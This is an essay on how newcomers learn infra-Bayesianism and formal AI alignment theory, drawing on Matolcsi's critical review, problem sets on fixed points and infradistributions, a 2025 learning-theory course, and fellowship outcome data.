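Matolcsi joined Kosoy's stream of the MATS fellowship with a background in pure mathematics. Towards the end of his three and a half months there, he wrote a critical review, which he published in February 2023. He said that after three months of reading and thinking about infra-Bayesianism, with Kosoy available to answer questions, he had not come close to understanding it in detail. He added that, according to Kosoy, only three people in the world fully understood the 2020 sequence. Two of them were presumably its creators.

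When Matolcsi began, he had read the problems set out at the start of each post, looked at the wall of formulas that followed, and assumed that the formulas solved most of them. What he found was mostly definitions, theory-building and conjectures. He compared infra-Bayesian agents with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent that considers every computable environment, and could rarely point to a desirable property that anyone had proved of the first and not of the second. He didn't think this reflected badly on Kosoy. The problems were hard, and basically only two people had worked on them for a few years. His verdicts on individual problems were mixed:

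| Problem | Matolcsi's assessment in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Learning at a reasonable speed from a very broad set of hypotheses | not yet attempted |
| Traps, where one wrong action does irreversible harm | would need a separate theory |
| Non-realizability | an improvement on classical theory, of unclear size |
| Games between infra-Bayesian agents | only preliminary results |
| Predictors that forecast the agent's choice | handled well |

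He examined the third of these in a technical companion post, *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (2023), which covers the part of the theory he had understood best. One example shows why the problem is real. An agent has a good move and a bad move, and considers only worlds in which each observation is an independent random draw. It plays the bad move as long as the observations alternate between 0 and 1, and switches permanently to the good move once the pattern breaks. If each observation is a fair coin flip, the agent makes 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 bad moves in total on average, and a biased coin can raise that only to about 2.2. By the usual standard it has learned successfully, but in a world where the observations do alternate, it plays the bad move forever.

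Matolcsi concluded that the general guarantees anyone could prove for infra-Bayesian agents were "pretty weak", though he thought it plausible that the theory brought a solution closer. He devised some of the later examples in the post, which explore the limits of infra-Bayesian learning. After three months, he could therefore produce small pieces of new work without understanding the whole theory in detail, which suggests that some contributions take less study than the remark about three people implies.

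Besides the shortage of results, Matolcsi had doubts about Kosoy's approach, which is to study idealised agents in the hope that real systems will approximate them. He accepted that this sometimes works. One can prove that a perfect chess player won't fall for a beginner's trap, and then reasonably expect that Garry Kasparov or the chess program AlphaZero won't either, without looking inside a brain or a neural network. But he expected the first dangerous AI systems to resemble Napoleon more than a perfect player. Napoleon had goals and sometimes changed his mind in response to evidence, yet a theory of ideal decision-making would have done little to help a British general predict him or a schoolteacher make him peaceful.

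Matolcsi was most critical of infra-Bayesian physicalism, an extension of the theory in which an agent cares about which computations the universe runs. Its mathematics forced every computation to have a value of zero or more, a restriction called the monotonicity principle. Such an agent would agree to create a hell in which people suffer for eons in exchange for an ice cream, because the ice cream adds value and the suffering subtracts none. Kosoy knew about the problem. The best answer Matolcsi had heard was that in a finite universe a hell would take up room that could have gone to something good. He didn't find this reassuring, and since he saw no way to remove the principle without changing the whole machinery, he considered physicalism a failed framework. He had also struggled greatly to calculate even the simplest toy example.

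### Kosoy's answers

Matolcsi's review quotes part of Kosoy's response to his worries about physicalism. She agreed that her arguments against particular objections might be completely wrong. But she thought that working out the mathematics was usually a better way to gain understanding than philosophical argument, at least while the mathematical understanding was so shallow.

Kosoy gave a more technical reply to a commenter on the review who thought the theory's success with predictors was an illusion. He argued that the Nirvana trick only makes the agent ignore certain cases, which one could simply have crossed out. She answered that the theory no longer needed the trick, and that he had missed the main point, which concerns agents that repeatedly play an arbitrary game against a predictor. A classical learning agent can fail to approach the best possible reward in such a game, whereas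 an infra-Bayesian agent provably approaches it. The proof excludes games whose outcome depends on what the agent would do in a situation that has no chance of arising.

This is an example of what Matolcsi had said was rare, a good property that infra-Bayesian agents have and classical ones lack. Kosoy also acknowledged that it describes what a good agent would achieve without providing an efficient algorithm, and that such algorithms then existed only for simpler settings. Matolcsi had praised the way the theory dealt with predictors, but he wasn't convinced that problems involving predictors mattered much for alignment. He and Kosoy disagreed more about how much the theory was worth than about what had been proved, and more study of the proofs would not have resolved that.

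Kosoy has since proposed a modification that removes the monotonicity principle Matolcsi objected to, and LessWrong lists an April 2025 post by Marcus Ogren called *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*. Matolcsi was right that the principle was a serious defect, but it seems to have been a defect of one version of the theory. A newcomer who read his review in 2023 and dropped physicalism because of the principle could not easily have known this.

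### Whom the difficulty deters and whom it attracts

Some people gave up on learning infra-Bayesianism, and others postponed it. One commenter on Demski's advertisement had kept the sequence on a reading list for some time and decided to leave it there a little longer, now that someone might be hired to explain it. Matolcsi had heard that a more readable version might come out within a few months, and advised anyone still interested to wait for it. Appel had said earlier, in a comment on his and Kosoy's introduction, that he was writing a "living textbook", which he would update as the theory changed. Waiting made sense for each reader, but it can leave an agenda short of people for years. Brittany Gelb's introduction, which Kosoy and Appel now recommend, began to appear in May 2025, more than two years after Matolcsi's advice.

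In 2020, Kosoy and Appel organised a group to read the sequence together online, partly in the hope of finding collaborators, and told readers with the right mathematical skills that there was plenty of "shovel-ready work" to do. Demski's posting nineteen months later suggests that this had attracted few people who could use the theory fluently.

Some people are drawn to infra-Bayesianism by the mathematics, though it puts most people off. Matolcsi applied to Kosoy's stream because infra-Bayesianism seemed the closest thing in alignment to his own training. He had met others with degrees in pure mathematics who became convinced that alignment was important and then went straight to the most mathematical proposal they could find. Looking back, he compared himself to a man with a hammer desperately looking for nails. He didn't think this applied to Kosoy, who he thought would have done programming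 or philosophy if she had believed it would help more.

This complicates the argument that difficulty is a useful filter. Wentworth may be right about the technical ability that hard problems demand, and infra-Bayesianism probably attracts people who have it. But if Matolcsi's description is accurate, it selects them for liking the mathematics rather than for judging the agenda promising. They may well do good work, but they may also spend months on the theory and then leave when they start to ask whether it is useful. Matolcsi observed this in a small circle of acquaintances, so it is hard to say how common it is.

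His main advice to newcomers was to choose a problem that infra-Bayesianism tries to solve and attempt it themselves before reading the theory. He expected that most would not get far, but they would understand better what the formalism was for and might find a framework in which progress was easier. He regretted not having spent at least a few weeks doing this himself. As a way of learning, it takes less time than three months of reading and addresses the complaint that readers can't see the point of the definitions. It is more doubtful as a research strategy. If most newcomers try to build their own framework and few succeed, the agenda gains no one to check or extend its existing results, and Matolcsi had named the small number of people working on it as a reason for its lack of results.

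### Why outsiders struggle to judge the agenda

Funders and prospective students who want to know whether infra-Bayesianism is worth supporting can ask its founders, who understand it best but have the most invested in it. Most other people know too little to check the founders' answers. In 2023, Matolcsi saw no strong evidence that the framework was especially promising, apart from Kosoy's hunch, and he believed she would agree that strong evidence did not yet exist. Newcomers were therefore being asked to spend several months on the framework based on one clever person's best guess.

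Matolcsi published his two posts, a review and a technical companion, on the same day, and LessWrong lists similar reading times for them (29 and 31 minutes). The review has 109 points and the companion has 9. Technical posts usually get fewer votes, so the gap isn't all due to infra-Bayesianism. Still, it suggests that many more people read his opinion than examined the mathematics behind part of it.

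After Kosoy replied, the commenter who had criticised the Nirvana trick said he was now persuaded that their philosophical approaches differed too much for him to study the theory in depth, so he couldn't respond to many of her technical points. His decision may have been reasonable, but it left the argument unfinished. Kosoy then had to correct part of her answer, because she had misdescribed how the physicalist version treats one kind of case. If the theory's main author can make this mistake, an outsider has little chance of noticing when a claim about the theory is wrong.

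When a research agenda is hard to learn, few people can check its results, so mistakes can last longer and correct results can get less credit. Matolcsi's review is valuable largely because it comes from someone who had done much of the work of learning the theory and had no stake in its success.

### Difficulty or doubt

Better explanations should keep some people who would otherwise leave infra-Bayesianism because it is hard to learn, but they may make little difference to people who doubt that it will help with alignment. The accounts include examples of both problems. Demski had no serious doubts and still couldn't use the theory. The critic of the Nirvana trick decided against it on philosophical grounds before studying it closely. Matolcsi had both problems, but the reasons he gave for looking elsewhere were mainly about the agenda's value.

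For many people the two reasons are hard to separate, because they weigh the time needed to learn the theory against the chance that it will be useful. A mathematician might think a successful contribution to the agenda would be worth 40 months of her other work, and put her chance of making one at 10%. She should then be willing to spend up to four months learning the theory, and would leave if it took six. She would stay if an introduction cut the time to three months, or if a new theorem convinced her that her chance was 20%. If she left, she could truthfully say it was because the theory was too hard or because it wasn't promising enough.

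Matolcsi's comparison with Napoleon applies to any theory of ideal agents, however well explained, so even a perfect textbook would not have answered that objection. It would have prevented his surprise at how little anyone had proved. A good summary could have told him this in an hour, and he might then have chosen another subject and saved himself three months. Exposition can therefore reduce the number of people who enter an agenda, which would benefit both the field and the people who stay out if the agenda really has little to offer.

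Matolcsi's later career doesn't settle the question either. He has worked at the European AI Office, and the recent posts on his LessWrong profile are about international coordination on AI, military power, and an argument about aliens based on how long the universe will have habitable planets. Someone might have moved on in this way after finding the theory too hard, or after understanding it and being unconvinced.

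More testimony like this wouldn't help much, because the people who write it are unusual. Someone who gives up on the second post after an evening has little to say and may not want to advertise the failure, while someone who leaves after months with a considered objection has material for an essay. Essays will therefore tend to overstate doubt as a reason for leaving. The replies to Demski lean the other way, because he had described the theory as promising and asked for help with a communication problem, which invited people to say they had found it confusing. People who learned the theory without much trouble are also missing, because nobody asked them why they stayed.

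The number of people who have tried to learn infra-Bayesianism is unknown. Demski mentioned "several" who had tried and given up, but didn't say how many others he had asked. To tell whether people stop because the theory is hard or because they doubt its value, someone would have to list people when they start studying it, before anyone knows how they will do, and then ask all of them at intervals what they understand and whether they still think it worthwhile. Fellowships already have a list of their own participants, because they know whom they admitted.

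## Problem sets and courses as a way in

Most of the people in those accounts tried to learn infra-Bayesianism by reading about it. Mathematicians more often learn a theory by working through problems until they can produce its main results themselves. The Texas mathematician R. L. Moore used a strict version of this method, giving students definitions and theorems and having them find the proofs without books. Learning this way takes longer than reading, but people who have found a proof usually know why each assumption is there and can adapt the argument to a new case.

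The main attempts to teach formal alignment through problem sets and courses are a 2018 set of problems on fixed points, a 2022 infra-Bayesian problem sheet and a 2025 online course in learning theory.

### Thirty problems on fixed points

People who wanted to work on agent foundations sometimes asked Scott Garrabrant, who wrote *Embedded Agency* with Demski, what mathematics to study. One of his answers was that he had found the introductory course in every subject helpful and later courses much less so. The other was to learn enough to understand all the fixed-point theorems. A fixed point of a function is an input that the function returns unchanged. For example, 2 is a fixed point of x/2 + 1. Garrabrant considered the two answers very similar because fixed-point theorems appear all over mathematics. In *Fixed Point Discussion* (2018), he assigns one to each of five branches: Brouwer's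 theorem to topology, Banach's to analysis, Lawvere's to algebra, Gödel's to logic and Sperner's lemma to combinatorics.

In November 2018 Garrabrant began posting a set of about 30 problems, which many participants in a summer fellows programme had already tested. The sequence *Fixed Points* collects them, along with examples of research that uses fixed-point theorems. He told readers that the mathematics went little further than a first course in each subject, and that they could look up any terms they didn't know.

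*Topological Fixed Point Exercises* begins with a path of n edges. Each point on the path is coloured blue or green, with the left end blue and the right end green. The problem is to show that an odd number of edges join different colours. For example, if the points on a path of five edges run blue, green, green, blue, blue, green, then three edges join different colours.

The quickest solution is to walk along the path and track the colour. The colour changes only at edges that join vertices of different colours. The path starts at blue and ends at green, so the colour must change an odd number of times.

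One reader posted a different solution, which counts the blue ends of edges. Each blue point inside the path belongs to two edges, and the blue point at the left end belongs to only one, so the number of blue ends is odd. An edge between different colours has one blue end, and any other edge has none or two, so the number of edges between different colours must also be odd. In the example, both ways of counting give five blue ends.

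Counting takes longer than walking, but it also works in two dimensions, where there is no single path to follow. Suppose we cut a large triangle into small ones and colour all their corners blue, green or red. The large triangle's own corners must have three different colours, and points along each of its sides may use only the colours at that side's two ends. We then count the blue–green sides of each small triangle and add up the results. A small triangle with all three colours has one such side, and any other has none or two. The total includes each interior blue–green side twice, because two triangles share it, and each one on the boundary once. Those on the boundary all lie between the large triangle's blue and green corners, and by the path problem there is an odd number of them. The total is therefore odd, so an odd number of small triangles have all three colours, which is Sperner's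 lemma in two dimensions.

Brouwer's fixed-point theorem follows from Sperner's lemma. In one dimension, the theorem is that every continuous function from the interval [0, 1] to itself has a fixed point. A number is coloured blue if the function moves it to the right and green if the function moves it to the left. If neither end is a fixed point, 0 must be blue and 1 must be green, because the function can't move anything out of the interval. However finely the interval is cut, some piece has one blue end and one green end (unless a cut lands on a fixed point), and as the pieces shrink, some of these two-coloured pieces close in on a single number. By continuity, the function can't move that number right or left, so it is a fixed point. Garrabrant splits the argument into two problems, with the intermediate value theorem as a halfway point. For a triangle, three colours stand for three directions,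 and the three-coloured triangles close in on a point. Shapiro (2015) gives this proof in full in *Sperner's Lemma and Brouwer's Fixed-Point Theorem* and notes that the method works in any number of dimensions.

### Agents that predict themselves

Suppose an agent announces the probability p that it will accept an offer, and its decision depends partly on what it announced. Let f(p) be the probability that it accepts after announcing p. The announcement is accurate only if f(p) = p, which means p is a fixed point of f. For example, if f(p) = 1 − p/2, the agent should announce ⅔. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that an accurate announcement exists whenever f is continuous.

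No announcement of p is accurate for a contrary agent that accepts when p is below ½ and refuses otherwise. But if the agent may toss a coin of any bias when p is exactly ½, it can announce ½ and make that accurate by tossing a fair coin. Kakutani's theorem extends Brouwer's to functions that, like this agent's response to p, take a whole range of values at a jump. Researchers at MIRI used it to construct reflective oracles, which allow agents to reason about other agents that are reasoning about them. They used Brouwer's theorem to construct logical inductors, whose theory Demski had compared with infra-Bayesianism.

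These theorems show that a fixed point exists but give no principled way to choose one, and a later problem shows how awkward this can be. A function that adds 0.2 to every number and stops at 1 has its only fixed point at 1, while one that subtracts 0.2 and stops at 0 has its only fixed point at 0. The same holds if 0.2 is replaced by a millionth, so a tiny change in how the agent responds to its own announcement can move the only accurate announcement from certain acceptance to certain refusal.

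The five-and-ten-dollar argument uses another kind of fixed point. Given any function f, we can define a program g that takes a piece of code x, runs x on itself and applies f to the result. Running g on its own code gives f(g(g)), so g(g) is a fixed point of f. The same construction with sentences instead of programs produces sentences about their own provability, and the proof of Löb's theorem uses one.

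### How far the fixed-point problems took people

The problems clearly taught some people some mathematics. Readers posted many solutions, some more elaborate than necessary. A physicist proved Sperner's lemma by integrating a vector field around the triangles, and said the calculus was unnecessary. Others got stuck, asked for hints and received them. When someone found a hole in one proof, its author agreed that the proof failed and didn't know how to fix it.

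Some readers weren't sure what the exercises were for. One person who solved nearly all the topological problems was glad to have them but "kinda skeptical about usefulness towards alignment". Another asked for a hint on the general form of Sperner's lemma, because learning the geometry seemed to lead too far from mathematics that was useful for AI risk. Garrabrant had told readers that the exercises weren't directly connected to AI safety, and he left the applications for the discussion afterwards. This order suits students who trust the teacher, but readers who doubt a theory's value, as Matolcsi came to, need to see the applications earlier.

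One exchange gives a rough idea of the time involved. A reader asked how long it would take, studying two hours a day, to get from basic algebra and statistics to reading a technical MIRI paper. Someone replied that they had started from there at the beginning of the year and could now make their way through the paper on logical induction. If they studied two hours a day, it took them a little over 600 hours to get to the point of reading a paper, though not yet writing one.

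The sequence also contains an open problem, which is roughly to find a space of agents rich enough to include one for every continuous way of responding to the agents in it. One mathematician wrote a paper proposing a solution. Alex Mennen found a mistake in it, and the mathematician then hoped that the remaining part, a derivation of Brouwer's theorem from a more general version of Lawvere's, might still be publishable. This shows that a clearly stated problem can attract work from outside, and there is no sign that the mathematician had needed the exercises.

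### Rebuilding worst-case reasoning

Appel modelled the 2022 problem sheet on Garrabrant's. He thought his and Kosoy's posts were a poor way to learn to prove new results or use the theory casually on other problems, because people get only so far by reading about something they never apply. Jack Parker and Connall Garrod, his co-authors on *Infra-Exercises, Part 1*, worked with Thomas Larsen to add definitions, proof sketches and commentary.

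The sheet is about the duality theorem, which Appel had once explained to Shimi with a picture of straight lines. Solvers start instead with a concave function and show that it is the minimum of all the straight lines lying on or above it.

For example, suppose an agent values a payoff x between 0 and 1 at h(x) = x − x²/2. The tangent to this curve at the point t is the line

$$(1-t)\,x + \tfrac{t^2}{2}.$$

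At x = 0.6 the curve has height 0.42. The tangents drawn at 0, ½ and 1 have heights 0.6, 0.425 and 0.5 there, all above the curve, and the tangent drawn at 0.6 has height 0.42. The same happens at every x, so h(x) is the smallest of the tangents' heights at x.

Solvers then find out what kinds of line can appear. The sheet puts three conditions on the function, and each of them carries over to the lines:

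| Condition | Meaning for the agent | Effect on each tangent |
|---|---|---|
| monotone | a higher payoff is never worth less | slope at least 0 |
| 1-Lipschitz | an extra payoff of d adds at most d to the value | slope at most 1 |
| 0-increasing | a payoff of zero is worth at least 0 | height at x = 0 is at least 0 |

Each tangent therefore multiplies the payoff by a number between 0 and 1 and adds a nonnegative constant, which makes it an a-measure for the case with only one possible outcome.

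The remaining problems replace the single payoff with a payoff for every outcome. A slope becomes a rule that assigns a number to each pattern of payoffs, and solvers connect such rules with measures, the weights used in integration. The straight lines become full a-measures. The problems thus lead from the shape of a curve to the result that an agent whose values are concave and meet the three conditions must act as if it were facing the worst a-measure in some set.

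In a comment on *Infra-Exercises, Part 1*, a reader worked through the sheet in order and ended with "Oh hey, worst case selection! That's neat." They had evidently reached the theory's central idea without expecting it. They also proved an optional theorem about separating a point from a convex set and skipped a few parts that repeated earlier arguments. Their solutions are good evidence that someone with enough mathematics can rebuild the theorem from the sheet.

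They also contain a mistake. The reader needs to show that a line which slopes the wrong way eventually drops below the function. If the function's value is p and the line's is l, the reader finds a point where the line has fallen to 2p − l and writes that this is less than zero, but with p = 3 and l = 4 it is 2. The proof is easy to repair because the line only has to be below p, which it is whenever l is greater than p. None of the other comments mentions the mistake. The commenter who worried that untrained readers might think they had proved something when they hadn't was probably right, because even a capable solver working without a teacher can miss an error.

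Other people went further than the sheet required. One found a short argument that covers several properties the sheet treats separately, and asked which other properties it would work for. Another published a full set of solutions in the style of the Moore method and invited readers to "nitpick them to death". These are small contributions to what Olah and Carter call digestion, made by people who had only just begun learning the material.

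### The missing second sheet

The authors admitted that the first sheet was rather distant from most of the later work. It doesn't cover agents that learn over time, so someone who finishes it understands how infradistributions represent worst-case values but still has most of the theory left to learn. Appel wrote that more sheets were on the way, and that he would publish the rough versions if nobody polished them. No second sheet seems to have appeared.

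The problem sheets stopped without explanation. Appel had also been planning his living textbook, and the three newcomers who polished the first sheet were working on a temporary project and released a series of introductory videos three weeks later. Continuing would have required someone to do the same work again. A problem sheet takes much less time to write than a textbook, but solvers who run out of problems halfway through the material have to go back to reading the posts.

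Viktoria Malyasova, the most prominently thanked of the sheet's testers, went on to do research. Malyasova was in Kosoy's stream at MATS early in 2023, and *Fixed points in mortal population games* (Malyasova, 2023), from that March, proves that a certain kind of fixed point exists. In these games, each turn brings together one random player from each of several large populations. After every turn a player survives with probability γ, and a newcomer with no memories replaces each player who dies. At a fixed point, the mixture of experiences in the populations stays the same from one turn to the next.

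Schauder's theorem, which extends Brouwer's to spaces with infinitely many dimensions, would give the answer, but it requires a compact set, in which no sequence can approach something outside the set. The set of all mixtures isn't compact, because players' histories can get longer and longer, and their limit is an infinite history that no player has. Malyasova gets around this by observing that in any stable mixture, the share of players who have lived through t turns must be (1 − γ)γᵗ. With γ = 0.9, newcomers make up 10%, players who have lived through one turn 9%, and those who have lived through two 8.1%. Mixtures with this age profile form a compact set, so the theorem applies. If the players also learn to respond well to a steady stream of similar games, then as their lives grow longer, the stable mixtures approach Nash equilibria, in which no player could do better by changing strategy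 alone.

The proof uses skills practised in both problem sets, including fixed-point arguments and the correspondence between measures and linear functions. It is only a modest step into research, since Kosoy had already stated the result to be proved and was guiding Malyasova. Still, it is the clearest case of someone going from these exercises to new mathematics. It is unclear whether the exercises made the difference, because someone who could help debug a problem sheet on functional analysis might have managed the proof without them.

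### Six weeks of learning theory

Gergely Szucs gave the lectures for the 2025 course, and Alex Flint handled the logistics. Szucs has a doctorate in mathematics from Stanford and had worked with Kosoy on her agenda for two years. He and Flint wanted a course that would enable people to solve a set of problems Szucs had written for a workshop in the summer of 2024. The full course would have been long, so they ran a trial of the first part from mid-March to late April.

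Each week of the course had a one-hour lecture, a one-hour discussion and a problem set meant to take two hours. The organisers built the course around the problems because, in their experience, problems got people to the point of using the material. Applicants had to submit solutions to two questions, one meant to be fairly easy and the other hard. The organisers used the answers to choose a group of similar ability and set the level of the course. The course cost $200. Participants got back $25 for each week they attended and $50 for completing the course, so anyone who finished paid nothing.

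A typical early result in this subject concerns a learner who has 1,000 candidate rules, one of them correct, and discards every rule that fails on an example. A rule that is wrong at least 5% of the time passes n independent examples with probability at most 0.95ⁿ. The chance that at least one such rule remains is at most 1,000 × 0.95ⁿ, which falls below 5% once n reaches 194. After 194 examples, the learner can be 95% sure that every remaining rule is right more than 95% of the time. A mathematics student can learn this proof in an afternoon. The proof assumes that the correct rule is among the 1,000, an assumption that infra-Bayesianism drops.

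The course therefore came to 24 hours, half of them spent on problems. Matolcsi's three and a half months would be about 600 hours at full-time pace, or 25 times as long. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the organisers never intended the course to take anyone as far as he got. Much more material comes afterwards. Kosoy's *Video lectures on the learning theoretic agenda*, which she recorded for MATS, run from idealised agents, traps and game theory to infra-Bayesian bandits and several lectures on problems involving predictors, and she left out physicalism. The recordings of the 2025 course came out that October, with notes and homework. Kosoy offered them as background for people who want to do research on her agenda, to use alongside her lectures, her reading list and Gelb's written introduction.

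Later courses have been longer. *The Iliad Intensive Course Materials* (Lang, Udell and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2026) describes a full-time, month-long alignment course for people with strong backgrounds in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science. About 20 people helped to write its exercises, solutions and notes. A month of full-time study is perhaps 160 hours, still far fewer than Matolcsi's.

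### Who gets in and who finishes

One reader with only school mathematics asked which textbooks they would need just to understand the course's example entry questions, and received some suggestions. Another guessed that their mathematics wasn't good enough to take part. The organisers promised to explain the subject from first principles, without advanced prerequisites, but that was little help to anyone who lacked general mathematical skill.

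The organisers reported "a very promising number of submissions" but gave no figure. They don't appear to have published how many people they admitted, how many finished or what participants did next. Attendance would be a weak measure of learning, because most of the refund depended on attending and, as advertised, none of it depended on solving problems. By the time the recordings came out, there was no plan to run the course again.

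The number of applications can greatly overstate how many people will take part. *Lessons from a failed ambitious alignment program* (2025) reports that 298 people applied to another programme that year, which invited people to spend up to five weeks on the hard part of alignment. About half the applicants had doctorates, but only about 15 people took part. The organiser mostly blames the programme's late and disorganised start, caused partly by a promise to give the first 300 applicants personal feedback, which only the organiser could provide. The learning theory course probably lost fewer people between applying and starting, because it required two mathematics problems and a $200 deposit, which take much more effort than an application form.

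That programme also shows why existing exercises are useful. The team planned to write its own guides to each research area, but this was far harder than expected, even for its more technical members, because they first had to learn the mathematics themselves. According to *Lessons from a failed ambitious alignment program*, the organiser would next time start with a reading list and links to existing material, including the infra-Bayesian sheet that Appel and his co-authors published in 2022. The sheet could still save others weeks of work more than three years after its publication.

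### From solved problems to new results

A correct solution shows that the solver has learned something, but it is weaker evidence of conversion, because an exercise is easier than a research problem. The solver knows that the statement is true and can be proved with roughly the tools of the last few pages. Someone else has also decided that it is worth proving. Malyasova's project kept some of these advantages. A researcher working alone has none of them and may spend a month trying to prove something false.

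Even if many graduates of the 2025 course went on to publish, the entry test would make it hard to tell how much the course had helped. Suppose that 100 people apply and 20 of them can already do research. With or without the course, each of these 20 has a 20% chance of publishing in the agenda, and each of the other 80 has a 1% chance. If the test admits 15 of the 20 and 5 of the others, about 15% of those admitted will publish, compared with about 2% of those rejected. Admitted applicants would be about seven times as likely to publish, even though the course had no effect.

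This is a selection effect, and a good entry test makes it larger. The test may still be sensible, since a teacher with room for 20 people should prefer those who can follow, and a group of similar ability is easier to teach. If more applicants passed than there were places, the organisers could have measured the course's effect by choosing among them at random. They could then have compared people of about the same ability who had and hadn't taken the course.

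What graduates could do next also matters. Kosoy was planning a mentorship programme for about the same time, and one person considering it put off deciding until after the course. Kosoy then cancelled that year's programme for lack of funding and directed people to a fellowship instead. If few participants went on to research in 2025, the course may have taught them too little, or they may have had nowhere to go. The organisers have contact details for everyone who applied, so they could still learn something about this by sending both admitted and rejected applicants a short questionnaire about what they have done since.

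## What fellowship cohorts show

The 2025 course in learning theory gave its participants background knowledge but no research problem or supervisor. Newcomers to a formal agenda usually look for both in a fellowship, where they spend a few months doing research under an established researcher while the programme covers their living costs. Reports by fellowship organisers are the closest thing to a count of how many people start on formal alignment and go on to publish in it.

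### How a mentored fellowship works

The best documented programme is MATS (formerly SERI MATS), which now places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort. Fellows apply to a stream, meaning one mentor or team with its own agenda, and work on a project in it for ten weeks. Many then stay for an extension of several months. According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, roughly 80% of those who apply for an extension are accepted.

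Applicants to Kosoy's stream at MATS must have proved original theorems, which her own mentorship programme also requires, and must solve a set of mathematical problems. Fellows get a weekly one-hour group video call with her, answers to written questions within a day or two, and detailed comments on their drafts. Demski also mentors a stream, on when people can justifiably trust an AI system. MATS says that fit for his stream is "roughly proportional to philosophical skill times mathematical skill", and offers each fellow an hour alone with him every week plus a two-hour group meeting.

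In an established branch of mathematics, a student would get this kind of supervision during a doctorate, but hardly any university has someone who could supervise a thesis on infra-Bayesianism. A fellowship mentor can also tell newcomers which problems are open and worth the effort, which is the part of what they need to learn that is hardest to write down. Kosoy has recruited through fellowships since at least the winter of 2022–23. In *Gauging interest for a learning theoretic agenda mentorship*, she recommended the PIBBSS fellowship in place of her own cancelled programme.

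### Theorists at MATS

MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives figures for the summer 2026 cohort. Applicants could tick more than one research track, so the first two rows overlap.

| Track ticked | Applied | Reached final stage | Ranked by a stream | Offered a place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 687 | 229 | 75 | 36 |
| Empirical | 1,683 | 638 | 147 | 107 |
| All applicants | 2,203 | 804 | 189 | 126 |

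People who ticked Theory received 36 offers, 29% of the total, but the share who went on to work on a formal agenda must have been lower. Only 19 offers went to people who had not ticked Empirical, so at least 17 of the 36 had ticked both, and some of them probably joined an experimental stream. In the following cohort, the Theory track also included projects on AI welfare, which involve more philosophy than proofs.

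The main evidence on what fellows do later comes from two surveys of alumni. In 2024, 72 alumni of the first four MATS programmes, which ran between the winter of 2021–22 and the summer of 2023, responded to a MATS survey. Of these, 49% had a job or internship in alignment, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. Of all respondents, 68% had published alignment research, most often as a LessWrong post.

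The 72 respondents were 46% of the alumni. The share of all alumni who had published would be about 31% if none of the others had published anything, and about 85% if all of them had. People whose research has gone well are probably more willing to fill in a form about it, so the true share is likely to be below the 68% found among respondents.

A second survey followed in the third quarter of 2025. MATS breaks down the answers of 106 alumni by cohort, and adding these up gives about 64% with a publication since the fellowship and about a third with a paper at a leading conference. Only 36% of respondents from the two most recent cohorts had published, compared with 77% of the rest, presumably because the recent cohorts had had less time.

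Neither survey separates theorists from experimenters. One respondent in 2024 was working on what "could be called 'prosaic agent foundations'" at MIRI, and another had organised two conferences on singular learning theory and alignment, which they thought would probably not have happened without MATS. Without the total number of theorists, these two cases don't give a success rate. The overall publication rates are weak evidence about formal agendas, because most fellows now do experiments, and an experiment can produce something publishable in a few months whatever the result. Anthropic reports that over 65% of the more than 200 fellows in its programme, which began in early 2025, have published work from their fellowship. The examples it lists are largely experimental.

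### Three months of agent foundations

A small programme called Dovetail gives a better idea of what happens when everyone works on theory. *Report and retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* covers its first cohort, which started in late 2024. The organiser had 14 applications and ended up with four fellows, including one from an earlier project. He turned some people down because their mathematics was too weak and others because it was too strong for him to help them.

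After three months, the fellows had written four explainers, two posts with small original results and two with ideas they had not yet formalised. They wrote no papers because, in the organiser's view, they had no results to put in one. They had spent most of the time getting up to speed, as in the earlier project, and the organiser concluded that this takes about three months in agent foundations. He also partly blamed himself, since he could think of researchers who had produced comparable results in that time.

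Over the three months, each fellow worked the equivalent of about six full-time weeks. The fellows chose their own hours and earned $25 an hour, so their combined pay of about $24,000 comes to some 960 hours, or 240 per fellow. If they had worked full-time throughout, they might have had twice as long to get past the learning stage.

The organiser encouraged explainers because newcomers have to work through unfamiliar papers anyway, and writing about a paper shows them where their understanding stops. He accepted that this might take time away from new results but thought it had been worth it so far. The first cohort therefore fits the worry that better support for newcomers mostly produces more exposition, though the fellows were writing to learn and had not finished. The organiser extended the fellowship by another four months because he expected results in the second half. Dovetail advertised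 the next round as ten weeks, with the possibility of continuing full-time for a year.

That change matters a great deal if a fellow needs 12 weeks to catch up. A ten-week fellowship would end before they were ready to start research, a 14-week one would leave two weeks for it, and a year-long one would leave 40.

PIBBSS, now called Principles of Intelligence, shows that some people can produce formal work much faster. It pairs alignment mentors with researchers who usually have at least a doctorate, often from sciences that study intelligent behaviour in nature. Two of the 12 fellows it hosted in London in the summer of 2024 did substantial mathematics in a formal agenda. Magdalena Wache wrote a full paper on factored space models, a way of describing cause and effect between a detailed account of a system and a coarser one. Yevgeny Liokumovich, an assistant professor at the University of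 Toronto, derived further terms in a formula from singular learning theory. Dovetail's fellows later read a paper on factored space models together.

Liokumovich could already do research mathematics, so he had to learn only what was particular to the agenda, and three months was enough. Exposition and mentoring can help most with this part of the learning. None of the 12 projects was about infra-Bayesianism or the rest of Kosoy's agenda. PIBBSS has since hosted a track of hers but doesn't seem to have published its outcomes.

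A newer organisation, Iliad, separates teaching from research. Its Intensive is a month of teaching, and in April 2026 it admitted 16 of 40 applicants. When someone asked whether two calculus courses, a probability course and self-taught linear algebra and real analysis would be enough, an organiser replied that they would probably have got into the April cohort. Kosoy's stream requires much more. But the Intensive spends only one of its twenty days on agent foundations and one on singular learning theory, so it can't teach either in depth.

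According to Iliad's *Announcing*, students who do very well can go on to a mentored Iliad Fellowship. The first cohort ran from June to August 2026. Iliad (2026) later added three more cohorts to start between October and December, citing the number and quality of its applicants. These fellowships last 11 to 14 weeks, and it is too early to expect much from them.

MIRI ran summer programmes years before any of these, and its summer fellows tested Garrabrant's fixed-point problems. There seem to be no published figures on how many of them later did research in agent foundations, which is unfortunate, since enough time has passed to see how their careers went.

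### What became of Kosoy's fellows

The public record is enough to follow three people who learned Kosoy's agenda by working with her:

- David Matolcsi joined her MATS stream in late 2022 and left with a critical review and a technical post that contained some small results of his own. He has since moved into AI policy.
- Viktoria Malyasova, in the stream at about the same time, proved the fixed-point theorem for populations of mortal players. It is unclear whether she continued with the agenda.
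- Gergely Szucs worked with Kosoy for about two years and then taught the 2025 course.

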